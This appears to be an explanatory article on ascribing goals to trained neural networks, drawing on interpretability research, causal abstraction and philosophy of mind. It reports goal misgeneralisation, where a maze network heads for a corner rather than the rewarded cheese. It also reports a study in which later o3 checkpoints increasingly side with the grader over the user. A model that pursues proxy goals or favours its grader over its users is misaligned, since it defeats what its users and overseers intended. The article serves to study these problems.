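# Ascribing goals to trained neural networks when no internal goal variable has been identified

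## What it means to say a trained network has a goal

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from instructions written by a programmer. People who build or study these networks often describe them by their goals, saying for example that a chess network is trying to win or that a robot controller is heading for the charging station. Such a statement is a goal ascription, a claim that a system is trying to bring about a stated outcome. Goal ascriptions are useful and often accurate, but in most cases nobody has found a part of the network that stores the goal. The ascription may be a guess about a hidden part that somebody will eventually find, or it may be a compact description of behaviour that doesn't depend on such a part.

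Anyone who ascribes a goal to a system claims both that it has some goal and that it has this particular goal rather than another. These claims need separate evidence. Neither implies that the network is conscious, so someone who believes no machine could have experiences can still hold that a chess program is trying to win.

### Stored targets and trained networks

In some machines the goal has a known location. A thermostat stores its target temperature on a dial or in a memory cell, and turning the dial from 70°F to 60°F makes the heater hold the room at 60. Similarly, a hand-written route planner has one line of code that names the destination, and the rest of the program compares possible routes and picks the shortest one that ends there. Anyone can check the planner's goal by reading that line, editing it and seeing where the new routes end. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced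 Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for programs like this planner, which search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the program. The dial setting and the destination line are both goal variables, meaning identified internal states that carry a system's goal, so that changing them changes what the system pursues.

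Nobody writes a goal into a trained network as a line of code. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and each layer multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results and passes them on. The multipliers, called weights, stay the same from one input to the next, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. Training starts from random weights, scores the network's outputs and repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that would improve the score. If the score measures error, it is called a loss, and training lowers it. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, the score is a reward, and training raises it. The result is a policy, which maps what the system observes to the probabilities of its actions.

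Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a thermostat that learns from rewards. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. After many rounds it settles on a sensible rule, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

The English version of that rule contains the number 70, but a network can follow the rule without storing that number. Suppose the network multiplies the temperature by −2, adds 140, and switches the heater on when the result is above zero. It switches at exactly 70, although it stores only −2 and 140, because the target is determined by their ratio (140 divided by 2). Anyone can work this out on paper for two numbers, but nobody can do it by inspection for millions.

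Researchers use probes and interventions to look for a goal variable. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a specified piece of information from a network's activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to one variable, made to see what else changes. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that it is the goal. A camera's memory card, for example, holds the position of everything in the frame, but the camera isn't pursuing any of it. Only an intervention can establish that a state is a goal variable, because the definition requires that altering the state alters what the system pursues.

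### A network in a grid

The running example is a small grid in which some squares are walls and one open square holds a target, which is a piece of cheese in many published versions. A network receives an image of the grid and gives a probability for each of four moves: up, down, left and right. A program carries out one move and shows the network the new image, repeating this until the network reaches the target or time runs out. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, built eight-by-eight mazes of this kind and used networks with 4.8 million weights. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of +1 and each step that didn't reach it gave −0.1, so shorter routes gave more reward. Episodes were limited to 200 steps.

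Suppose the trained network takes a short route to the target in grid after grid, and an observer says that its goal is the target. From this, we can predict how the network should behave in new situations. It should go around a wall placed across its usual path, still reach the target from a different starting point, and end at the new square if the target moves. Changes that leave the task the same should make no difference. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction of this last kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grids written as text, and found that reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping start and finish, had no statistically significant effect on how well it did.

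Whether a network has a goal and which goal it has can be tested separately. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) considers a policy that solves a maze in which the start and the target never move. The policy may have memorised one sequence of moves, in which case it gets stuck when the start changes. It may instead travel reliably to the square where the target used to be, or reach the target wherever it is. New walls and new starting squares therefore mostly test whether the network has a goal at all, while moving the target tests which goal it has. If a network finds its way round every new wall to an empty corner, that is evidence that it has some goal, but also evidence that its goal is not to reach the target.

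### Why the reward is not thereby the goal

A trained network's goal may differ from what its trainers rewarded, so knowing what they rewarded is not enough to identify the goal.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is "optimized to do" from what it "optimizes for". In their example, the designer of a bottle cap searched for and found a shape that would keep water in, but the cap itself does not search for anything. A trained network can likewise be optimized to do something without optimizing for it. Once training ends, the network's outputs no longer depend on the training objective. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action a given the observed state s, and the reward is not among its inputs. An engineer could delete the code that computed the reward without changing the network's behavior.

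Reward shapes a network's weights, but as Turner (2022) points out in *Reward is not the optimization target*, selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the target is the only red thing in the grid, training favours networks that reach red things as strongly as it favours networks that reach the target. Langosco and colleagues trained a network in mazes where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the network passed it by and went to the corner, even though it had been rewarded for reaching the cheese throughout training. "Its goal is the cheese" was false, or at least a poor description, but an observer could not have discovered this from the training mazes.

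Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested how many exceptions would stop a network from learning to go to the corner instead of the cheese. They mixed in layouts where the cheese lay away from the corner. With standard training, the network kept going to the corner until about 10% of the layouts separated the two goals. In a variant where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough. Their theorem shows why a few exceptions may not help. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the layouts separate cheese from corner. A network that always takes the best route to the corner then loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any network scoring within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this one. The theorem shows only that this is possible. Which network training finds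 depends on what the learning method picks up most easily, which the reward does not determine.

A trained network could still have reward as a goal. Turner expected that trained agents would not, in general, come to value reward first and foremost, but a language model, unlike a maze network, has already learned from text describing graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite; the other set reverses these preferences. The difference between the copies'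 coding habits shows how far the model sides with the grader. That difference tended to grow from early to late versions, while the model's leanings between other authorities stayed comparatively flat. The measure does not distinguish between pursuing the grader's approval for its own sake and pursuing it as a means to something else. But it lets researchers investigate how reward relates to a particular network's goals instead of settling the question by definition.

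### What a missing goal variable can mean

When no goal variable has been identified in a network, sometimes the only reason is that nobody has looked, or that those who looked used too weak a method. Arghal and colleagues tried to read the contents of each grid square from their model's activations. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, was right 39.1% of the time, while a probe with an added non-linear step was right 75.7% of the time. A researcher with only the linear probe might well have reported that the model had hardly any map of the grid.

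The phrase can also mean that the information is present but spread over many parts. The two-number thermostat is a small example, since neither number is the target but together they determine it. Something similar may be happening in Arghal and colleagues' model. In preliminary experiments, they replaced its activations with activations from a grid where the target or the model's own position was different. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they did it at every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text.

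A network may also have no internal state that plays the role of a goal. Imagine a grid network made up of several thousand rules of thumb, such as "if the target is up and to the right and there is no wall above, go up". Every rule uses the target's position, but no state marks the target as the thing to reach. Editing one rule changes the moves in the few situations it covers, so sending the network to a different object would mean rewriting nearly all of the rules. From outside, it could still look just like a planner. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay on how goals relate to internal machinery, makes the point with a maze-solver that might run on good heuristics or on depth-first search, which follows one route to its end, backs up and tries the next. Adam Shimi, whose literature review the essay draws on, objected in a comment that the two kinds of solver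 would behave alike only in the mazes used for training and testing. This seems likely for any set of rules small enough to build. If he is right, the difference would eventually show up in behaviour, though perhaps in a maze nobody has thought to try.

A failed search rarely reveals which of these situations obtains, and the difference matters a good deal. A weak instrument calls for a better one, and a scattered variable calls for broader interventions. If no state plays the role, then either the ascription is false or something other than a stored goal makes it true. (Goal realists, who hold that goals come before behaviour in the order of explanation, and goal reductionists, who hold that goal talk only classifies patterns of behaviour, part company here.)

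### Four jobs for a goal ascription

Much also depends on the purpose of the ascription. Someone might use it to predict the network's next moves in familiar kinds of grid, or to explain those moves, for example by saying that the path bent left because the target was on the left. They might also use it to forecast behaviour in grids unlike any in training, or to work out what to change to get different behaviour. An ascription can serve some of these purposes well and others badly.

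The claim that its goal was the cheese predicted the corner-going network's behaviour perfectly throughout training, but failed in new situations. Brown and Young studied networks whose ascribed preferences did predict new choices. They trained each network to reach one kind of object, or two kinds in succession, and then offered it pairs drawn from 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never appeared in training. Although nothing in the training forced the choices to be orderly, preference scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly forecast the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Brown and Young could also forecast a network's preferences from its training history. Their simulation describes each network by ten numbers that change during simulated training, and uses 57 further settings fitted once for all 298 networks. The ten numbers are part of the researchers'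 model, and nobody has located them among a network's 4.8 million weights. The forecasts could help someone decide which objects to train on and in what order, but not how to change what a finished network pursues by altering its internals.

A decoded representation can also help explain a network's behavior even when attempts to edit it do not change that behavior. When Arghal and colleagues' language model made moves that were wrong for the real grid, an average of 57.9% of those moves were right for the map their probe had decoded. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. But editing single layers at the positions where the probes had decoded the map did not change the model's moves.

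*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test for whether a goal explains what a system does. Under this test, a system acts for the sake of an outcome if it would adapt its policy when its actions had different consequences. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right nine times in ten. If the cheese is then mostly on the left, and the mouse learns of the change, it starts going left. A network trained to reach a target on a grid generally wouldn't adapt in this way. If its controls were rewired after training so that "left" moved it right, its weights would stay fixed, so it would generally still choose "left" when the target was on the left, and move away from it. The paper concludes that such a network is usually not an agent by itself, but that the network together with its training process is one, because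 retraining under the new controls would have produced a different policy. It also concludes that a thermostat is not an agent by itself. If its heater were replaced with a cooler, it would switch the cooler on in a cold room, even though its target temperature is on a dial that anyone can read and change.

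## When a higher-level description is legitimate

Many respectable scientific terms name no particular part of the system they describe, so a goal ascription that names no part of a network is not necessarily a stopgap until somebody finds the real mechanism. Temperature, for example, is not a property of any single molecule in a flask of air, and no component of the air stores it. It is a higher-level description, which groups many detailed physical states under one term. In a gas, temperature measures the average energy of the molecules' motion, and countless arrangements of molecules share the same average. A chemist can predict how the gas will expand without knowing which arrangement is in the flask.

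### One term, many mechanisms

That formula holds only for gases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, temperature in a solid depends on how the molecules vibrate in place, temperature in a plasma is something different, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" when different underlying mechanisms can realise the same higher-level state.

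In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. Humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain. If pain were a single kind of brain state, they would all have to share it, and their nervous systems are probably too different for that. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to the special sciences, that is, every science except basic physics. Fodor accepted that each individual event an economist describes is a physical event, but denied that each kind of event in economics matches a kind in physics. The nearest physical match for "payment" would be a long list of alternatives (a coin changing hands, ink on a cheque, or a signal between two banks), and such a list doesn't appear in any law of physics.

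The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example of what a purely physical account would miss. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. The next digit will almost certainly be another 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw and intends to do can predict this. A list of nerve signals and muscle contractions doesn't yield the same generalisation, because people can learn the emergency number, notice a crash and press a button in an unlimited number of physically different ways.

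Trained networks vary in a similar way. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of one small language model that differed only in their random seed. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to", where the answer is "Anna". All ten versions were 91 to 99% accurate. To find out which attention heads (components that move information between words) carried the answer, they replaced some heads' outputs with outputs from a sentence that had a different answer, and checked whether the model's answer switched. One head was enough in two of the runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five. This doesn't show that the ten versions use different methods, since several heads in one version might share a calculation that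 a single head does in another. But "it names the person who received the bag" is a good description of all ten, including the eight in which no single head carries the answer.

Multiple realisability is compatible with some forms of reduction. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that it allows local reductions, with one formula for pain in humans and another for pain in octopuses, just as temperature has one formula in gases and another in solids. Sober's *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* criticises the idea that multiple realisability refutes reductionism, which includes the claim that physics can explain each single occurrence that the special sciences explain. The matching claim about networks is hard to dispute, since anyone who has the weights can recompute every output.

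There is no general formula, however, for calculating an arbitrary grid network's goal from its weights, the way a physicist can calculate a gas's temperature from the speeds of its molecules. Goal ascriptions can still be legitimate. People used thermometers long before anyone connected heat with molecular motion and, as *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) points out, biologists studied inherited traits before they knew about DNA. Olah, who works on reverse-engineering neural networks, thinks a theory of the small parts is valuable because it can support trust in the large-scale theory within certain limits and suggest where that theory will fail. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature very well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting that failure requires a finer-grained theory.

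The lack of a formula linking weights to goals matters most when someone extends an ascription to new conditions. The network that Langosco and colleagues trained went to the cheese in its training mazes but headed for an empty corner once the cheese moved. Its behavior in training gave no indication of this, but such a formula would have predicted it. Physicists could check one thermometer against another even without a molecular theory, whereas researchers have no agreed instrument for measuring goals. And while the formula for gases holds in every flask, researchers may have to work out the formula for goals separately for each network, if the ten training runs are any guide.

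### The exclusion argument

A description can also predict well without naming a cause. A falling barometer predicts storms without causing them, and a network's goal might predict its moves in the same way. Kim developed the best-known argument of this kind about human minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as four principles that are each plausible but seem inconsistent together.

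The principle of mental causation is that some events have mental causes, as when Jennie eats a peach because she wants one. Donald Davidson defended this principle by distinguishing between having a reason and acting on it. A student may want to impress the teacher but ask a question only because he wants to know the answer, and this "because" seems to be causal.

Physical completeness is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Philosophers defend it by citing conservation laws and the success of neuroscience in tracing behaviour to the brain. We hardly need such evidence for neural networks, because the weights and the input fix the probability of every move, and engineers can check each step of the arithmetic.

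Irreducibility is the principle that mental causes are distinct from physical ones, and multiple realisability is one of the main arguments for it. If humans and sharks can both be hungry for fish while their neural activity differs, then hunger is not identical to either kind of activity.

Finally, the exclusion principle is that no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time unless it is overdetermined, as when a match and lightning set fire to the same house at once. Jennie's desire and her brain state are not independent in the way the match and the lightning are, because the desire supervenes on the brain state, meaning that it cannot differ unless the brain state also differs. On a stricter reading, an event with one sufficient cause cannot have any other cause, even a partial one.

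A grid network moves left, supposedly because its goal is on the left. Its activations are sufficient for the move. If the goal is distinct from the activations, and the move is not overdetermined, then the goal did not cause the move. One response is to give up irreducibility and identify the goal with whatever activations realise it in this network, in which case it causes whatever they cause. This works well for the route planner with its one line of code, but is less satisfying when nobody knows which activations those are. Another response is that the argument proves too much, since it may apply just as well to biology, geology and economics, and few people would conclude that recessions never cause unemployment.

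### Causes at the right level of detail

The replies that matter most here reject the exclusion principle by looking more closely at what a cause is. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, and she pecks at a scarlet target. The target's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) explains that citing scarlet as the cause is overly specific, because Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red too. Yablo uses the term proportionality for the requirement that a cause contain as much detail as the effect depends on and no more.

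On James Woodward's account, one variable causes another, roughly, if some intervention on the first would change the second. Woodward discussed experiments in which Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can produce the same average rate, and so encode the same intention. If an experimenter could swap one such sequence for another, we would expect the monkey to reach for the same target.

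List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn these ideas into a definition. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if two conditions hold:

- in every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present;
- in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

They illustrate it with a drug that comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg and cures patients at 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "A dose above 50 mg" is too vague to be the cause, since 100 mg would not have worked, and "a dose of exactly 150 mg" is too specific, since 200 mg would have worked too.

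Kim's exclusion principle is false on this definition, because scarlet was sufficient for Sophie's peck and yet red made the difference. List and Menzies also consider a more careful principle, that an effect never has difference-making causes at both levels. They show that this is true of some systems and false of others. If the effect would have followed even if something else had realised the higher-level cause, then the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which is the reverse of Kim's conclusion. If the effect depends on the particular realisation, both can be causes.

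Kim's defenders can answer that making a difference isn't the same as producing an effect, and that only the neurons or the activations produce effects. That dispute matters little to someone who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour, because they need to know what makes a difference to it. A more practical difficulty is that testing whether a goal makes a difference requires finding out what the network would have done with another goal and everything else the same. This takes one edit in the route planner, but when nobody has found a network's goal variable, the only way may be to train another network, which changes much besides the goal.

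List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies this account of causes to AI. An engineer can describe a computer as electricity flowing through microchips, as a series of binary operations or as a running application, and software engineers can't do without the application-level description. List argues that beliefs and goals provide another level of description, which an accurate account of the algorithm doesn't make false. Whether a system's goals cause its actions then depends on the level of its control variables, the variables whose changes lead to systematic changes in the outcome of interest. John Campbell holds that human actions have control variables at the psychological level but none at the physical level, even though the psychological depends on the physical. List asks whether the control variables for an AI system's actions always belong to the algorithm, or sometimes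 to the system's representations and goals. Campbell's claim about humans may not carry over to neural networks, because engineers can set any activation to any value and have to find out case by case whether anything systematic follows.

List does not accept every goal description that happens to fit. A chess computer picks the move with the highest score on its objective function, but one can also describe it as a system that takes each position to exactly one next position. A thermostat is likewise just a mechanical device. Since these descriptions work and are arguably simpler, List declines to treat either machine as a choice-making agent. He would do so only where that gives a clearly better explanation, for instance where a system is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible. (He takes explanatory success as evidence of agency, where Daniel Dennett sometimes takes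 it as the definition.)

Oddly, this standard makes an opaque trained network a better candidate for goal ascription than a chess program whose objective is written in its code, partly because people understand the network less. List mentions a possible answer for chess, which is that the redescription has not really eliminated the goal if nobody can state the rule from position to position without mentioning the objective function.

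### Intervening below and above

Difference-making tests one cause at a time. To ask whether a whole higher-level account fits a network, researchers use causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from two causal models, each of which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable's value from others. The lower model, L, might be the network itself. The upper model, H, might have just two variables, a goal and a destination, and the rule that the destination matches the goal. A translation τ turns states of L into states of H, and a companion translation ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The upper model is an abstraction of the lower one if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

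τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where Run(Lᵢ) is the state that the lower model reaches after intervention i. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result upwards must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the upper model.

Suppose a network moves through a grid with a room at the left end and another at the right. Three of its units each store "left" or "right", so together they have eight possible states. The rest of the network finds a route around any walls to the room on the side that most of the three units store.

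| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Majority, and so destination | Units that would reverse it if changed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | left | left | none |
| left | left | right | left | 1 or 2 |
| left | right | left | left | 1 or 3 |
| right | left | left | left | 2 or 3 |
| right | right | right | right | none |
| right | right | left | right | 1 or 2 |
| right | left | right | right | 1 or 3 |
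| left | right | right | right | 2 or 3 |

Only 12 of the 24 possible changes to a single unit alter the destination, and none of those 12 starts from a state in which all three units agree. If the same input normally sets all three alike, a researcher who edits one unit at a time will never redirect the network and might conclude that it has no goal variable. Something similar could explain why Arghal and colleagues changed their language model's moves only when they replaced activations at every layer at once.

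The network does have a goal variable, which is the majority value of the three units. If all three start on "left" and are then set to "right, right, left", the network goes to the right-hand room, which translates into the upper model as "goal right, destination right". Translating the intervention first gives the same result. It counts as setting the goal to "right", and the upper model then gives "destination right". The two routes agree for all eight settings of the units. Setting unit 1 alone has no counterpart in the upper model, because whether it changes the goal depends on the other two units. The majority is also the proportional cause of the network's going left. "Left, left, left" is sufficient but too specific, since "left, left, right" would have had the same effect.

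*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines an alignment as a set of lower-level variables for each upper-level variable, together with a function that maps the values of that set to the value of the upper-level variable. Here the set is all three units, and the function takes their majority. A function that made the goal "left" whenever an odd number of units store "left" would fail the test, because "left, left, left" and "left, right, right" would count as the same goal but lead to different rooms. The majority would also fail if unit 1 alone decided the destination whenever a wall blocked the way. The claim that the majority is the goal variable could therefore have been false, even though no single unit stores the majority.

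A higher-level description is harder to justify for a trained network. Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. According to the paper, looking at the network's weights provides no insight into whether it implements this algorithm. Researchers could not find the algorithm's variables by grouping neurons, but they did find them after rotating the activations, which means describing a layer with new coordinates that each mix several neurons.

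### When any system fits any model

If a translation may redescribe a system before grouping its parts, it matters a great deal which redescriptions are allowed. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) recounts Putnam's 1988 argument that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that steps through a limited number of states. For example, a rock's physical state might be slightly different every second, while a machine goes through states A, B and A. If we label the rock's states in the first and third seconds "A" and its state in the second "B", the rock has run the machine's program under that labelling.

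The natural objection is that the rock matches only what the machine did, not what it would have done with a different input. David Chalmers therefore required the parts of a system to stand in the same causal relations as the parts of the machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* instead requires independent outputs for distinct inputs, which relabelling a wall cannot produce. These requirements may rule out rocks and walls, but a neural network does respond differently to different inputs, and its parts do affect one another.

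Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem returns for networks. If the translation can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit. Roughly, the result holds because a sufficiently complicated translation can carry out the algorithm itself, even if the network doesn't. It can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables, and pick activations that will lead to the required output.

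Their experiments are more worrying than the theorem, because they found alignments even in networks that could not do the task. The task was to name the recipient in a sentence, and the algorithm had one inner variable that recorded the order of the names. They trained flexible translations, copied the supposed variable from one sentence's activations into another's, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm required. It did so 100% of the time in untrained language models with random weights.

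One proposed restriction allows only linear translations, such as rotations. In a model with 410 million weights, Sutter and colleagues found that a complicated translation gave near-perfect results at every stage of training, whereas linear ones came close only once training was complete. This is some reason to trust the linear results, because they tracked the model's actual ability. But linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task. The restriction may also exclude real variables, since small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them non-linearly. However, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

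Even a well-behaved translation may not be unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that alignments between a pair of models are not unique, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where the network represents each upper-level variable. If a later unit in the three-unit network added up the other three, a researcher could identify the goal variable with that unit or with the majority of the other three, and both choices would pass. This kind of ambiguity is harmless because both choices give the same goal.

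Other philosophers would allow only "natural" groupings of physical states, or would require an independent account of what the internal states represent. Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition as an account of what it is to implement an algorithm, but deny that every implemented algorithm explains what the network does. People rarely want to explain only the behaviour they have already seen, so a good translation should keep working on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible translations on sentences with one set of names and tested them on another set, the translations did badly. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

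The same test matters for goals. In mazes where the cheese always lies in the corner, an algorithm that seeks the cheese and one that seeks the corner make the same moves. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a network that solves those mazes implements both algorithms under some translation, so finding one of them inside it is no evidence about which goal it has. Moving the cheese out of the corner distinguishes the two algorithms, because no translation can make a cheese-seeking algorithm agree with a network that goes to an empty corner. Requiring a translation to be both simple and successful on new inputs rules out the known trivial cases, but nobody has shown how simple it must be or how many new mazes it must work on. Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to vary with the kind of system and task.

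## The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them reliably predicts what it does. On this view, someone could be right about a network's goal without knowing anything about its internal workings. Tests for causal abstraction, by contrast, need access to the network's activations and a proposal about what they encode.

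### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three strategies for predicting a chess computer's next move. One is the physical stance, in which we would work out the machine's exact physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the input energy through the circuits until the machine prints a move. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables. People mostly use this stance to predict breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine won't reply because it isn't plugged in.

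From the design stance, we would assume that the machine works as its designers intended and trace the instructions of its program to predict its move. In the same way, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we would work out the most rational move, given the machine's goals and information, and predict that the machine will make it.

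Predicting from the intentional stance takes the least work but can go wrong in the most ways. Like a design-stance prediction, an intentional prediction fails if the machine malfunctions. It can also fail when the machine works exactly as designed, because a poorly designed chess computer may miss the best move. Even so, by 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope of predicting the computer's move was to work out the best one and expect the computer to play it.

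The design stance is of limited use for trained networks because nobody designs the working parts that training produces, and no plan describes what each part is for.

### How to ascribe beliefs and desires

*True Believers* (Dennett 1981, also in *The Intentional Stance*, 1987) sets out the procedure. The interpreter first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, the interpreter predicts that the system will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

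By default, we ascribe to a system every true belief that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. For people, we start with desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then add desires for whatever they think is the best means to these. We assume at first that the system is perfectly rational, and assume less rationality when our predictions fail.

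Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and some cheese at the hole on the right. We expect it to go right, even if we know nothing about maze experiments or the mouse's training. In another of Dennett's examples, a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. If it has learned only a series of bodily movements, it will jab its nose into empty air when we move the bar an inch further away. If we think it wants the food, we expect it to take a fifth step.

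The grid network's image shows the walls, the target and the network's own position, so we would ascribe to it true beliefs about these and a desire to reach the target. If the network walks into a dead end, we could conclude that it has missed a wall, that it plans badly or that it has a different goal. We may not be able to tell which from behaviour alone, because ascribing beliefs requires assumptions about desires, and vice versa. For example, we may infer that a man standing under a tree believes it is raining, but only if we assume that he wants to stay dry.

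For animals, Dennett breaks into this circle by appealing to natural selection, which makes it safe to assume that they generally want what helps them survive and reproduce. The obvious counterpart for a network is the reward used in training, but the desires this suggests the network "ought" to have are only a first guess. The reward would have given the wrong answer for Langosco and colleagues' corner-going network, which they had rewarded for reaching cheese.

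We also learn very little about mechanism from successful predictions of this kind. Dennett expects that if we asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. We can predict this because mathematicians can generally get the answer right and want to. The same prediction would hold for any Martians we could talk to, whatever their brains were like, so its success doesn't show how anyone multiplies. Dennett compares such explanations to loans, because they take the system's intelligence for granted and the theorist eventually has to explain what makes it intelligent.

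### The queen that comes out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program represented many things explicitly, but none of its representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

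Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks what might be going on inside such a program. It could build the goal while running. A general rule for bringing out the highest-rated piece would produce the goal "deploy the queen" in the opening, even though the programmer never wrote that goal down. Cummins finds this case boring and assumes that Dennett meant a program that never represents the goal at all.

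That could happen in several ways. The program might consider low-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other piece has an acceptable move. If its scoring rule favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, it will reach the queen too soon. Or its tactics for controlling the centre might be so weak that good opponents can force the queen out to protect the knights, in which case, Cummins remarks, getting the queen out is the opponent's goal. Or the program might contain an instruction to deploy the queen early, which the machine carries out without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled.

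The example shows that we can usefully predict a system's behaviour by ascribing an attitude to it even when nothing stored in the system has the same content. It doesn't show that the program has no stored goals, since it may well represent checkmate as one. It also doesn't show that the queen's early moves have no internal explanation, since the order in which the program considers its pieces would explain them.

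It is also doubtful that the program literally thinks it should bring out its queen. Cummins argues that a belief must be something that can be used as a premise in reasoning and assessed against evidence. The program's record of the current position can meet these conditions, but its tendency to bring out the queen doesn't.

It is no easier to justify calling the tendency a goal. If opponents stopped threatening the knights, the program with weak tactics would no longer move its queen early or take any steps toward doing so, while the program that considers its pieces in order would still bring the queen out. The designer's remark is good enough for someone trying to beat either program, but anyone who wants to repair one, or predict how it will play against unusual opponents, needs to know which kind it is.

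### What makes a pattern real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses an idea from information theory to explain how a remark like the designer's can be more than a handy way of talking and describe something real. Listing the dots in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the picture consists of five black bars with white gaps between them, we can describe it more briefly by saying that each of the ten rows has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. If a few dots break the pattern, we can list them as exceptions and still use fewer than 900 bits.

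On Dennett's definition, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description. When the data is a picture, the method of description has to work for any other picture too. This rules out naming one picture "A" and sending a single letter, because names for all the possible pictures would have to be as long as the full list.

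We can do the same calculation for the grid network. Suppose an observer records 1,000 of its moves and wants to send them to someone who already has the images the network saw. Each move is one of four, which takes two bits, so the full list takes 2,000 bits. Suppose also that the description "it takes the shortest route to the target", including a rule for choosing between equally short routes, takes 200 bits and correctly predicts 950 of the moves.

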